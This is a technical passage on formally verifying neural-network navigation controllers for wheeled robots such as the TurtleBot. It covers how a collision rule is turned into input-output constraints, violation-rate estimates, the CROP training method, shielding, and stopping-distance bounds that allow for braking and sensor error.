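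One surviving controller first moved forward with the obstacle at about 0.42 metres, and the other at about 0.88. A step is collision-free from just above 0.185 metres, so the first controller forgoes between four and five safe steps and the second almost fourteen. The second treats nearly the whole range of its lidar as too close, so it will probably take longer routes and may fail to reach a target near a wall. However, the gap in the collision constraints matters less for these two controllers, because both should stop approaching a wall long before they are 173 mm from it.

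This kind of query is useful beyond the TurtleBot, because a safety constraint alone favours the controller that does the least. A second query of the same form can measure what the robot gives up, but only in the best case. SAT at 0.42 metres means that at least one observation with an obstacle at that distance leads to FORWARD, perhaps only one with the target in a convenient direction. The controller may not usually advance there.

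### Lidar readings that no real room produces

Neighbouring rays often hit the same wall, but a box lets their readings vary independently. The figure of 752 may therefore reflect the box more than the controllers.

Amir and colleagues argue that any sensor reading is possible because a robot without a map sees only its immediate surroundings and may encounter any arrangement of obstacles. This argument applies fairly well to this robot, whose rays are 30 degrees apart. Even at the minimum distance of 135 mm, neighbouring rays are 7 cm from each other, so a thin post could be placed on each ray at a chosen distance to produce any seven readings in the box. The legs of a few chairs could form a fairly similar arrangement.

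The readings are possible, but many are rare, and the result of the check doesn't account for how rare they are. The high success rate in training suggests that the robots seldom met the bad observations in ordinary arenas, or met them without serious consequences. Checking a single observation also can't show whether a controller would ever steer the robot into that situation. Someone choosing between controllers can reasonably ignore these limits and take one that passes, but if the only available controller fails, someone needs to look at the counterexample and judge whether the robot could end up there.

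The answer is also less convincing for denser sensors. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses 15 rays about 13 degrees apart for a similar task and takes its safety properties from earlier studies. At that spacing, large jumps between neighbouring readings require much thinner obstacles, and a box that lets each reading vary independently represents real rooms less accurately.

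Sparse rays have the opposite weakness, since an obstacle can stand between them. At 185 mm, neighbouring rays are almost 10 cm apart. A chair leg halfway between the centre ray and the next one is less than 5 cm from the robot's centre line, so the robot will hit it if it drives straight on, yet all seven readings may show free space. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses the same arrangement of seven rays, acknowledges that a controller can meet every requirement and still collide with something between two rays. This seems more serious than the unrealistic readings, which may lead an engineer to reject a good controller, because here a controller that passed verification can still hit the chair leg.

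Later work has mostly avoided the problem of unrealistic readings by starting from readings the robot actually takes. *Case Study* (2024) does this while a TurtleBot is driving, using a reachability tool to compute all the states the robot could get to, based on the current lidar measurements. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) checks a TurtleBot 3 after training, state by state along its recorded paths, and allows each observation an error of 0.01. The lidar input has 20 values instead of seven, and the controller outputs continuous speeds. Checking each state takes 2.5 seconds on average, and checking a whole path takes nearly four minutes. Every observation in such a check is close to one that really occurred, but the result applies only near the paths the robot drove, while a proof over the box holds for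 rooms that nobody has tested.

### What later researchers did with the benchmark

The team released its code and controllers as *Artifact for Paper* (2022), so others can rerun the queries. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) reran 2,340 of them in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* and got 2,126 counterexamples and 214 UNSAT answers, the same totals as for the collision queries in 2022. This match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both teams used the verifier Marabou and included Guy Katz.

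Each of the 214 UNSAT answers now comes with a proof that a separate program can check. Marabou splits the problem into cases based on the network's ReLUs until the linear constraints in each case contradict one another. For each case, the proof stores a list of multipliers. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding the results gives an expression that must equal zero, but the bounds on its variables keep it below zero. The checker only has to redo this arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover every possibility, so it can be far simpler than the verifier.

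Such proofs get long even for a network with 32 ReLUs. On this benchmark they contained about 25,500 lists of multipliers on average, most of them for intermediate bounds that Marabou had derived. Isac and colleagues traced which of these bounds the final contradictions depended on and deleted the rest, which cut the average by 68.6%, to about 8,000. The time to check a proof fell from 0.32 to 0.11 seconds, while verification slowed slightly, from 0.55 to 0.58 seconds. The proofs guard against a bug in Marabou but do not check the choice of intervals, so a wall at 150 mm remains outside the box.

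Another approach is to repair a controller that fails. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) estimates which regions of the input space lead trained mapless-navigation controllers to take unsafe actions. It then adds a control barrier function, a safety layer that corrects actions that would take the robot into danger, and leaves the trained network unchanged. The experiments cover an indoor ground robot and an aquatic drone. Since 752 of 780 controllers failed a collision check, repair is an attractive alternative to training hundreds more in the hope that one passes. However, the estimate of the unsafe regions is probabilistic, so it offers less certainty than an UNSAT answer for the same region.

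## One English rule written as several different formulas

The TurtleBot constraint with the 185 mm limit is one way to formalize the rule "if an obstacle is close in front, do not go forward." Four other studies of robots that navigate without a map start from this rule or a close variant but express it in different formulas. The formulas differ because the rule leaves some choices open, and those choices affect which controllers pass. The differences don't reflect rival schools of thought about safety, since each of the four studies has Davide Corsi or Luca Marzari as an author.

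### The four versions

In the formulas below, x₀, x₁ and so on are the inputs, and y₀, y₁ and so on are the action scores. The lidar readings are normalised, so 1 is the longest distance the sensor reports.

The earliest version comes from Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*. Their TurtleBot 3 moves at a constant speed, and the controller only chooses whether to go straight or to turn left or right at 90 degrees per second. They state the rule in English: if there is an obstacle too close to the left and one in front, turn right, whatever the target is. A second rule is its mirror image. They write out a formula only for a different machine, an industrial arm that must not rotate a joint beyond its left limit:

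> x₀ = 1 and x₁, …, x₈ in (0, 1) ⇒ y₀ < [y₁, …, y₁₁]

Here y₀ is the score for rotating the joint further left. The square brackets mean that y₀ must be lower than at least one of the other scores.

Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, give a formula for the front obstacle itself. The robot has 11 lidar rays, and x₅ is the one pointing straight ahead:

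> x₅ in [0, 0.05], the other ten rays in [0, 1], target anywhere ⇒ action ≠ 4

Action 4 is forward movement. A "task-level" constraint encodes an engineer's knowledge of the task, such as the robot's size and speed.

The third formula is an illustration in Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced a method called CROP. It uses five rays, with x₂ in the centre, and three actions, with y₀ as the score for going forward:

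> x₂ in [0, 0.05], x₁ and x₃ in [0.03, 0.08], x₀ and x₄ in [0.95, 1], target anywhere ⇒ y₀ < y₁ and y₀ < y₂

The last version is a constraint called M1, from Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), whose study of shielding uses the same seven rays as the TurtleBot constraints. M1 has no cut-off for "close". It limits the forward command by an amount that depends on the clearance, so its general shape is:

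> forward command ≤ g(clearance ahead)

The function g gives the largest command allowed at each clearance. The study states M1 in negated form, as a query for the verifier.

### How close is close

Marchesini and colleagues measured their threshold of 0.05, the minimum normalised distance the robot needs at top speed to turn and avoid an obstacle in front. A single threshold is enough if the robot always moves forward at the same speed.

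Because 0.05 is a normalised value, the distance it represents depends on the lidar's range. If the range is 3.5 metres, 0.05 means 17.5 cm, which is close to the 18.5 cm of the earlier constraint. If the range is one metre, it means 5 cm, which is less than the smallest reading the earlier TurtleBot could produce, so a box of such readings would contain no inputs that robot could receive. Anyone who reuses a published constraint therefore needs the sensor range as well as the formula.

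The threshold also depends on what the robot does instead of going forward. The robot from 2020 can't stop or turn on the spot. At a speed of v metres per second and a turning rate of 90 degrees per second, it follows an arc with a radius of about 0.64v metres. At 0.2 metres per second, it moves another 13 cm towards a wall before it is travelling parallel to it, and its body needs additional room. If the controller correctly outputs "turn right" but does so any later than that, the robot still hits the wall.

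A speed limit that varies with clearance, as in M1, suits a robot that can choose its speed. Suppose g allows half the clearance per second, so the robot may drive at 0.2 metres per second when it has 0.4 metres of free space, and at 0.05 metres per second when it has 0.1 metres. If its top speed is 0.2 metres per second, a fixed clearance threshold has to be 0.4 metres to be safe at every speed. The robot could then never reach a target 0.3 metres in front of a wall, while the varying limit lets it approach slowly.

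M1 needs a more complicated query because it relates an output to an input, which a box with a condition on the outputs alone cannot express. One workaround is to pass the input through to the output, as in the aircraft-taxiing benchmark. Another is to cut the clearance into slices and apply the limit at the near end of each slice to the whole slice. With 5 cm slices and the g of this example, the sliced limit is too strict by at most 0.025 metres per second. The original constraint holds if every slice passes, but a counterexample from a failed slice may lie between the sliced limit and the real one, so someone has to check it against the original formula.

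### Two readings of "do not"

With separate actions, "do not go forward" can mean that forward scores below every other action or that it scores below at least one. The difference already appears with three actions:

| Forward | Left | Right | Robot's choice | Forward below every other? | Forward below at least one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | forward | no | no |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right | no | yes |
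| 1 | 2 | 3 | right | yes | yes |

In the second row, the robot correctly turns right but still violates the first reading because forward outranks left. Only the second reading is equivalent to "forward is not selected" (with a tie for first place counted as a violation). The 2020 arm formula and φ3 for aircraft use the second reading, while the CROP formula uses the first.

The gap in violation rates between the two readings grows with the number of actions. A controller that ranked six actions at random would violate the rule one time in six (17%) if the rule means that forward must not be selected, and five times in six (83%) if it means that forward must rank last.

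The strict reading can also make a set of rules impossible to satisfy. Suppose obstacles in front and on the left trigger both rules. Forward must then score below left, and left below forward. If each rule restricts a single ray to the lowest 5% of its range and leaves the others free, the two boxes overlap in 5% of each. Every observation in the overlap violates at least one rule, so the two violation rates add up to at least 5% for any controller. The second reading avoids this conflict because the robot can turn right.

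The 2023 paper on task-level constraints by Marchesini and colleagues uses both readings. It formally defines "never select" by the strict inequality, but its algorithm counts a violation only if no other action scores higher than forward. The published violation rates are hard to reconcile with that algorithm. Across ten partly trained controllers, they averaged 81.5% for the forward rule, 73.9% for the left rule and 74.2% for the right rule, a total of about 230%. A controller that ignored obstacles would choose each action equally often in all three boxes, so under the algorithm's reading its three rates could total at most 100%. To exceed that, the controllers would have to steer towards obstacles on every side. Under the strict reading, a random ranking of five actions would give 80% for each rule, or 240% in total. The software may well have used the strict inequality for these figures,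 though the rates alone don't prove it.

The argument for the strict reading is that many training algorithms choose actions at random, with probabilities based on the scores, so a second-placed action still has a fair chance of being chosen. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities (softmax), the scores 2, 1 and 3 in the second row give forward a probability of 24%. But even when forward comes last, with the scores 1, 2 and 3, its probability is 9%. For a robot that samples its actions, it would be more useful to directly bound the probability of going forward. After training, Marzari and colleagues have the robot always take the highest-scoring action, so the second reading is the right one for their robot.

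### What the other rays may show

The sentence about an obstacle in front mentions only one direction, but a box needs an interval for every input. In the task-level formula, the ten other rays can take any value. In the CROP formula, each of the four other rays is confined to an interval of width 0.05. Out of all the readings with an obstacle in front, this leaves a share of:

> 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625

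That is about one in 160,000. A proof of the formula would cover only that share of the front-obstacle readings. The share shrinks with more sensors, and with 21 rays, as on the robot in the CROP experiments, the same kind of box would cover less than one part in 10²⁵. By comparison, the earlier 185 mm constraint keeps about 63% of the possible side readings, since each of the six side rays may lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1 metre.

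These shares measure volume, not how often a robot gets the readings. The narrow box describes an ordinary scene. If its five rays are 45 degrees apart, a flat wall across an open floor fits the box when the wall is between 0.021 and 0.05 away. A cupboard halfway along one side would take the scene out of the box, although driving forward would be just as wrong. The narrow box also suits the strict reading, because the two outermost rays are clear and going forward is the worst of the three actions.

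A box can also be too narrow because the engineer has translated "an obstacle" badly. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation*, studied a warehouse robot with 51 rays. Their rule for an obstacle near the left requires all ten left-hand rays to read below 0.25, so it misses a pillar that only three of those rays hit. If readings were spread evenly, the formula would cover about one in a million of the cases in which at least one left-hand ray reads below 0.25. No single box can express "at least one of these ten rays reads below 0.25", so the rule has to be written as ten constraints, each restricting one ray and leaving the other nine free.

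Wide boxes cause a different problem when the rules prescribe an action instead of prohibiting one. The warehouse robot must turn right if there are obstacles to the left and in front, turn left if they are to the right and in front, and go straight if they are on both sides. In a dead end, all three conditions hold. If the boxes leave the remaining rays unconstrained, as the one formula the paper spells out does, no controller can satisfy all three rules. The overlap has so little volume that it barely affects any measured rate, but it guarantees that a verifier can find a counterexample. Prohibitions such as "do not go forward" are safer, because several can hold together as long as one action is still allowed.

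Some experimental evidence supports leaving irrelevant inputs free. Marchesini and colleagues trained one set of controllers with small, fixed-size boxes around each unsafe state and another with boxes that allowed the target to be anywhere. The second set performed better.

### From a verdict to a violation rate

A wide box usually contains a counterexample, so a yes-or-no check fails most controllers without ranking them. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli therefore measure the violation rate. Their tool uses branch-and-bound to split the box into pieces and compares the ranges of the action scores in each piece. If the highest possible score for forward is below the lowest possible score for left, forward is never selected in that piece. If the lowest possible score for forward is above the highest possible score for every other action, forward is always selected. The violation rate is the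 share of the box's volume taken up by pieces that fail.

The 2020 tool, SFV, is only "semi-formal" because it estimates the range of each score by running the network on sampled points. Samples can miss the extremes, so the estimated range can be too narrow. On one whole input box with a true output range of about 0.0091, 20 samples gave a range of 0.0063, while the verifier Neurify, which uses interval methods, gave 11. SFV came within 1% of Neurify's results on three aircraft properties in a fraction of the time, but its answer isn't a proof. *Formal verification of neural networks for safety-critical tasks in deep reinforcement learning* (2021) introduced ProVe, a fully formal tool from the same three authors.

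Measured by this rate, controllers in the TurtleBot task were rather safe at the start of training because they hardly moved. Much later, after many successful runs, their safety got worse again while their success rate stayed high, because they were learning shorter paths that ran closer to obstacles.

Even ProVe is too slow to run repeatedly during training, so Marchesini and colleagues estimate the rate by running the network on random observations from the box and counting the violations. On the ten controllers mentioned above, ProVe found an average rate of 76.53% across the three rules in about 157 seconds. A sample of 100 observations gave 76.00% in about 0.05 seconds, a difference of 0.53 percentage points, or a relative error of 0.69%.

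The gap with 100 samples is this small partly because of luck and partly because of averaging. A rate r estimated from m samples has a typical sampling error of √(r(1 − r)/m), which is about 4 percentage points for one controller and one rule. Averaging over ten controllers and three rules reduces it to about 0.8 points. With 10,000 samples, the averaged error should fall below 0.1 points, but the published gap is still 0.36 points, so most of the gap probably comes from ProVe's approximations or from a difference in how the two methods count.

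Sampling works well for rates like these because violations are common. But if a controller violates the rule on only 1% of the box, 100 random samples will miss every violation 37% of the time. Such misses do little harm during training, where the estimate only sets the size of a penalty, but they mean sampling can't replace a verifier as the final check.

A violation rate also isn't a probability of failure, as the 2020 paper points out, because the observations in a box are not equally likely. For example, the warehouse robot study compared ordinary training with two methods that start in easy rooms and move on to harder ones. One of these methods had the lowest violation rate (6.9%, against 10.4% for ordinary training) and the fewest collisions. The other had a violation rate of 9.4%, also lower than ordinary training, but slightly more collisions than ordinary training.

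### Five clean records and five counterexamples

Corsi, Amir and colleagues tested five controllers that had no collisions in 100 trials. The verifier found a counterexample for all five.

If a robot completes a hundred trials without a collision, we can be 95% confident only that its collision rate is below about 3% per trial. A robot that makes a hundred trips a day could still crash nearly three times a day. But as with the 780 TurtleBot controllers, an operator can't tell from the counterexamples how often these five would crash.

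If every available controller has a counterexample, the operator can add a shield. Corsi, Amir and colleagues consider the added computation significant because the shield has to validate every decision. Comparing a decision with the constraints takes little computation, so most of it presumably goes into finding a replacement that satisfies all the constraints at once.

They use verification to decide when the shield is needed. Before deployment, a tool divides the input space into regions where the controller is safe and regions where it may not be. The shield then runs only when the current observation falls in a region where the controller may be unsafe. This reduces use of the shield most when those regions are small and the robot seldom enters them. A controller that breaks the rules across much of the space would need the shield nearly all the time.

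The strength of the guarantee depends on how the tool finds the safe regions. The study uses ε-ProVe, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, which estimates the output range from samples and attaches a probability to the claim that a region is safe. A formal verifier can then confirm those regions. The mapless navigation experiments omitted this step, so the decision to leave the shield off relied on the statistical estimate alone. A violation in a small part of a region labeled safe could therefore go unchecked.

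### Constraints built from collisions

All the formulas so far require an engineer to anticipate the dangerous situation. Marchesini and colleagues recorded how many of their hand-written constraints applied at each collision during training. The average was below one, so some collisions weren't covered by any constraint. To fill these gaps, they generated an extra constraint after each collision. For a simulated drone, whose rules would have been hard to write by hand, they used only generated constraints.

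CROP, short for Collection and Refinement of Online Properties, develops this idea. When the robot collides, CROP takes the observation from one step earlier and the action a that the robot chose there. It then creates the constraint:

> every input i in [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ] ⇒ do not choose a

The number ε is small and arbitrary, so nobody has to know the robot's top speed or shape. The box extends only downwards from the observed values. This makes sense for the lidar rays, since a lower reading means a nearer obstacle, but that reason doesn't apply to the target's direction.

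A box this small covers almost nothing. The robot has 21 rays and two inputs for the target, so the volume is ε²³. CROP therefore merges constraints that forbid the same action in similar situations. Two constraints count as different if there is at least one input for which:

- one of the two intervals lies inside a danger range ψ, such as [0, 0.09]
- the two intervals are more than β apart, with β = 0.1 in the experiments

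When CROP checks whether two constraints are similar, it treats an obstacle on the far left and one on the far right as separate cases, but ignores a difference between two long, harmless distances. To merge two similar constraints, it takes the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds for each input. In one merged constraint from the paper, the outermost ray can have any value between 0.25 and 0.7.

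### How merging can forbid a safe action

The merged box contains both original boxes and everything between them, including combinations of readings that led to no collision. Suppose the robot drives forward into a thin post, and one step earlier one ray read 0.05 and its neighbour 0.14. In another collision, the readings were swapped. With ε = 0.01, the intervals for the first ray are [0.04, 0.05] and [0.13, 0.14]. The gap between them is 0.08, which is less than β, and the same is true of the second ray, so CROP merges the two constraints if the other inputs agree.

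In the merged box, both rays range from 0.04 to 0.14. When both are 0.14, the nearest obstacle on these rays is almost three times as far away as the 0.05 that the same paper treats as enough to avoid a collision at top speed. Going forward is then safe, but the merged constraint forbids it. For these two rays, 98% of the merged area lies outside both original boxes. A smaller β would prevent this merger but leave a longer list of tiny constraints.

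CROP can also penalise the wrong action. In the experiments, the robot can wait or take one of five other actions, and in one of the training environments the obstacles move. If an obstacle runs into a waiting robot, the resulting constraint forbids waiting. If every action would have led to a collision, the mistake happened earlier, but CROP penalises only the last step.

These errors matter less in CROP than they would in a specification, because the constraints serve only as a penalty in training. After a collision, CROP samples 10,000 points from each constraint's box and subtracts the estimated violation rate from the robot's reward. An overly broad constraint therefore makes the robot somewhat more cautious rather than failing it. CROP also deletes the whole list of constraints at the start of each training episode, mainly to keep it short, so a bad merger lasts one episode at most.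 But training then doesn't produce a set of constraints that someone could inspect or give to a verifier. To formally check the finished controllers, Marzari and colleagues went back to five hand-written rules.

### What CROP improved

Marzari and colleagues compared four versions of the PPO training algorithm, running each ten times. One used CROP's penalty, one a penalty based on hand-written rules, and one a simple penalty for each collision. The fourth (LPPO in the table) was designed to keep the number of collisions below a set limit. The table shows averages from a test environment not used in training. The formal check adds up the violation rates for the five hand-written rules, using controllers trained among moving obstacles.

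| Training method | Successes in the test | Collisions in the test | Formal check, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 8.8 | 1.8 | 1.66 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.2 | 84.9 | 1.83 |
| Collision penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.17 |
| Collision limit (LPPO) | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.03 |

The clearest result is that the hand-written rules failed. With them, the robot reached almost as many targets as with CROP but had nearly fifty times as many collisions, presumably because many dangerous situations lay outside the rules' five boxes. The robot could pass through obstacles in training, so where no rule applied, it could take a shortcut by driving through one.

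CROP's advantage over the plain collision penalty is much less certain. CROP averages 1.8 collisions and the penalty 2.4, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.5. Most of the improvement over the hand-written rules therefore seems to come from penalising every collision in some way, which needs no formula. The paper also reports up to 11,740 "fewer collisions" in training, but it derives that number from the violation rate over the sampled points, so it refers to bad decisions on sampled observations rather than actual collisions.

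In the formal check, CROP's total was 9% lower than the hand-written rules' total and 24% lower than the collision penalty's. This is a fairly demanding test for CROP, because its controllers had not trained on the five rules. However, the controllers trained with hand-written rules did better on the two rules about turning left and right. Many of the differences are also smaller than the spread between runs. The team also drove a real TurtleBot 3 with controllers from CROP and from the hand-written rules, but published that comparison only as a video.

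### Developments since 2025

*Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by the same group. It keeps the violation rate as a training penalty and adds a probabilistic guarantee to the sampled estimate. Marzari and colleagues report fewer unsafe states and better performance than existing methods, on standard benchmarks and in real robot navigation.

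A guarantee of this kind typically states that the estimate is within a margin ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ. (This ε has nothing to do with the size of CROP's boxes.) A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of samples:

> m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence requires about 26,500 samples. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so a robot with 50 rays needs no more samples than one with five. A verifier's work, however, can grow steeply with each added input. Even if no sample violates the constraint, this margin still allows violations on up to 1% of the box. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so it doesn't help if the box is too narrow or a merged constraint forbids the wrong thing.

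Newer work extends the estimate to controllers with memory. A recurrent network keeps an internal state from earlier steps, so the same lidar readings can lead to different actions depending on what the robot saw before. A rule such as "do not go forward" therefore has to hold for the possible histories as well as for the box of current observations. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a tool for such controllers, RNN-ProVe, and tests it on navigation in simple grid worlds. The average violation rate was about 1% on a 4 × 4 grid, 13% on an 8 × 8 grid and below 1% on a 16 × 16 grid, and each estimate took milliseconds. The rate doesn't rise steadily with grid size, so a low rate for a controller in one environment is weak evidence about a controller in another.

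## Stopping distance as the source of the bounds

Verifiers and sampling tools both take the bounds of a box as given, so neither will detect a bound that is too short for the robot to stop. The TurtleBot moves in fixed 5 cm steps, so addition was enough to find its bound. A robot that changes speed needs a longer calculation, because doubling speed quadruples the braking distance, and the robot may still be accelerating when an obstacle comes too close.

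Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) did this calculation for wheeled robots in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that a robot that respects the resulting distance never hits a stationary obstacle. Their work involves no neural networks, but the proof covers any controller, hand-written or learned, that stays within the control envelope they provide for the robot's actions.

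### Deriving the distance

The distance depends on the robot's current speed v and on three properties of the robot:

- b, the deceleration its brakes reliably achieve
- A, its highest acceleration
- ε, the longest time between two control decisions, including sensor delay, computing time and the delay in the motors

The robot may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than:

> D(v) = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

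Suppose the controller commands maximum acceleration and cannot change that command for ε seconds. In that time the robot covers εv + Aε²/2, and its speed rises to v + Aε. Braking to a stop then takes another (v + Aε)²/(2b). Adding the two distances and multiplying out gives the formula.

The term v²/(2b) is the braking distance from the current speed, and Aε²/2 + εv is the distance the robot covers before the next decision. Multiplying the second distance by A/b gives the extra braking distance for the speed gained before that decision.

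A robot with A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, travelling at 0.5 m/s, can cover 0.055 m and reach 0.6 m/s before its next decision. Braking from 0.6 m/s takes another 0.18 m, so D is 0.235 m. The formula also reproduces the distances that Mitsch and colleagues list for stationary obstacles. For a robot at 1 m/s with a delay of 0.05 s, it gives 0.6025 m, and they list 0.61 m. Rounding up is right here because rounding down would leave the robot a few millimetres short of the distance it needs.

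The delay ε and the braking b strongly affect the required distance. If ε is 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s, the robot in the example needs 0.365 m. If a smooth floor halves b, the robot needs 0.415 m. Both values must therefore be measured on the actual robot, with b measured on the worst floor it will drive on.

The bound has to leave room for one decision to accelerate fully towards an obstacle. An input-output constraint restricts the controller only when the input satisfies its precondition, so when the obstacle is a millimetre beyond the bound, the network may output anything, including full acceleration.

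The derivation assumes a straight line, but it also covers curves, because a robot can't end up farther from its starting point than the length of its path. To simplify the arithmetic in the proof, Mitsch and colleagues measure distance along two perpendicular axes and use the larger value. This makes the rule up to 41% stricter when the obstacle lies on a diagonal. For stationary obstacles, the path-length argument also works with straight-line distance, which is what a lidar measures.

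The model also treats the robot as a point and adds its shape to the obstacles. On a real robot, D is the free space between the body and the obstacle, so the bound on a lidar reading has to include the distance from the sensor to the edge of the body. With the TurtleBot's minimum reading of 0.135 m, the 0.235 m above would become a reading of 0.37 m. All distances below are free space.

### Covering a curve with boxes

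If the obstacle is no farther away than D(v), the robot must brake. As an input-output constraint, this reads:

> distance ≤ D(speed) ⇒ commanded acceleration = −b

The distance limit D rises with speed, so the precondition isn't a box. A single box that covers all speeds up to 0.5 m/s must use the value of D at 0.5 m/s, which is 0.235 m. This box contains every dangerous state, but like any fixed clearance threshold, it also keeps slow robots farther from walls than necessary. A robot moving at 0.1 m/s needs only 0.035 m, but it must brake at 0.235 m and comes to rest at least 0.2 m from the wall.

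Dividing the speeds into five bands reduces the problem. Each band uses the distance for its top speed:

| Speed (m/s) | Brake if the obstacle is within (m) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.115 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.235 |

The stopping distance for each band has to be calculated from the band's top speed, because a lower speed, such as the middle of the band, leaves the faster robots without enough room. If the last row used 0.17 m, the distance for 0.4 m/s, a robot 0.2 m from a wall and moving at 0.5 m/s would be allowed to accelerate for one more cycle. It would then hit the wall at about 0.26 m/s, even if it braked fully from that point on.

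The gain from more boxes can be calculated from areas in the plane of speed and distance. With a single box, 57% of the boxed area consists of states in which the formula doesn't require braking. This share falls to 19% with five boxes, 10% with ten and 5% with twenty. Each doubling roughly halves this share, so the first few boxes help far more than the later ones.

Each box adds a verifier query, which takes little compute for a small network, but the number of boxes grows quickly when a bound depends on more than one input. The formula also applies to the nearest obstacle in any direction, so the engineer needs a separate box for each ray, as with the warehouse robot. Seven rays and five speed bands require 35 boxes. Checking only the rays ahead would take fewer, but the constraint would then also have to limit steering, or the robot could steer into an obstacle beside it.

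A verifier that handles nonlinear formulas doesn't need the bands. The engineer can give it one large box and the condition "the distance is greater than D(speed), or the robot brakes". Li and colleagues rewrite regions of other shapes in the same way. Using one box removes the waste, but the verifier has to bound the square of the speed along with the network.

This all assumes that the controller receives the robot's speed as an input. The TurtleBot controller with nine inputs did not receive it, and for such a network the single box with the top speed is the only sound choice.

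### Why "brake exactly fully" is a poor postcondition

In the model, the emergency action is a deceleration of exactly b. That is reasonable for a program with a line of code that applies the brakes, but not for a network whose output is a continuous number. To satisfy "output = −1" throughout a box, the network's output would have to be constant there. Many controllers pass their output through the function tanh, which keeps it strictly between −1 and 1, so in exact arithmetic they would violate the constraint on every observation. The equality would also be hard for a verifier to prove, because its bounds on the output are slightly loose.

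Simply relaxing the postcondition to "output ≤ −0.8" would be unsafe, because the distance of 0.235 m assumes a deceleration of 1. The engineer has to assume the weaker braking in the derivation as well. With b = 0.8, D(0.5) becomes:

> 0.25/1.6 + (1/0.8 + 1)(0.005 + 0.05) = 0.28 m

For 4.5 cm of extra distance, the network may output any value from −1 to −0.8, and the robot still stops in time.

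Mitsch and colleagues prove safety for the same change in the formula, but they introduce it because the robot may accelerate on good ground and then have to brake on slippery ground, where only part of the commanded deceleration takes effect. If both problems can occur, the two factors multiply. When the network outputs 80% of full braking and the floor delivers 90% of that command, the robot decelerates at 0.72 m/s², and the distance rises to about 0.305 m.

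When the robot is stopped, the postcondition is stricter than the envelope because it doesn't let the robot stay where it is with zero acceleration. This difference is harmless if a negative command only applies the brakes. If a negative command makes the robot reverse, the engineer should exclude standstill from the braking box and add a constraint for it that only forbids moving forward.

A constraint can also ask for something gentler before it asks for braking. Mitsch and colleagues replace A in the formula with the acceleration the controller actually chooses, partly because constant hard braking is inefficient and uncomfortable. Holding a speed of 0.5 m/s for one more cycle and then braking at 0.8 m/s² takes 0.207 m. The top speed band can therefore have two boxes:

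- obstacle between 0.207 and 0.28 m away: the acceleration must not be positive
- obstacle closer than 0.207 m: the acceleration must be at most −0.8

A controller that slows gradually as it approaches a wall satisfies both constraints, whereas the single box would force it to brake sharply at 0.28 m. Each additional band requires another box.

Some controllers output a speed instead of an acceleration. For these, a similar calculation gives the function g in constraint M1, which is the highest command allowed at each clearance. If the robot isn't already moving faster than the command u, it stops within a distance of εu + u²/(2b), which must not exceed the clearance. With b = 1 and ε = 0.1, a clearance of 0.4 m allows 0.8 m/s. The earlier illustration, in which the robot could cover half the clearance per second, allowed only 0.2 m/s at that clearance, a quarter of the speed these brakes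 allow.

### What sensor error adds

The precondition refers to readings, which may differ from the true distance and speed, so the bounds have to allow for the error. If the distance reading can be too high by up to Δ, an obstacle that reads D + Δ may really be at D, so Δ has to be added to the bound. If the robot may be faster than its speed reading by up to Δv, the stopping-distance formula has to use v + Δv. Mitsch and colleagues prove safety for an error in the robot's own position and for an error in its speed, in separate models. The position error enters their formula in the same way as the distance error does here.

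The table shows the effect for illustrative errors of 2 cm in distance and 0.05 m/s in speed. All distances are in metres, rounded up to the next millimetre.

| Speed reading (m/s) | No errors, full braking | Sensor errors | Braking at 0.8 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.082 | 0.127 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.115 | 0.162 | 0.135 | 0.187 |
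| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.170 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.260 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.280 | 0.345 |

Sensor error doubles the distance in the lowest speed band and adds about a quarter in the highest. It also makes narrower bands less useful, because the 0.05 m/s of uncertainty remains however finely the engineer divides the speed range.

The last row contains a trap. If the robot's top speed is 0.5 m/s, its sensor may report up to 0.55 m/s. A box that ends at 0.5 would leave the fastest robots without any constraint at all, so the top band has to extend to the highest possible reading:

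> distance in [0, 0.345], speed in [0.4, 0.55], all other inputs in their working ranges ⇒ commanded acceleration ≤ −0.8

The bound of 0.345 m still suffices, because it already allows for a true speed of 0.55 m/s.

The derivation also assumes that the errors have hard limits. Sensor error is more often given as a standard deviation, in which case some readings will fall outside any finite limit. Mitsch and colleagues accept such limits, for example two standard deviations, but point out that the guarantee then becomes probabilistic. If the errors are normally distributed, about 5% exceed that limit, half of them in the harmless direction.

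### Obstacles that move

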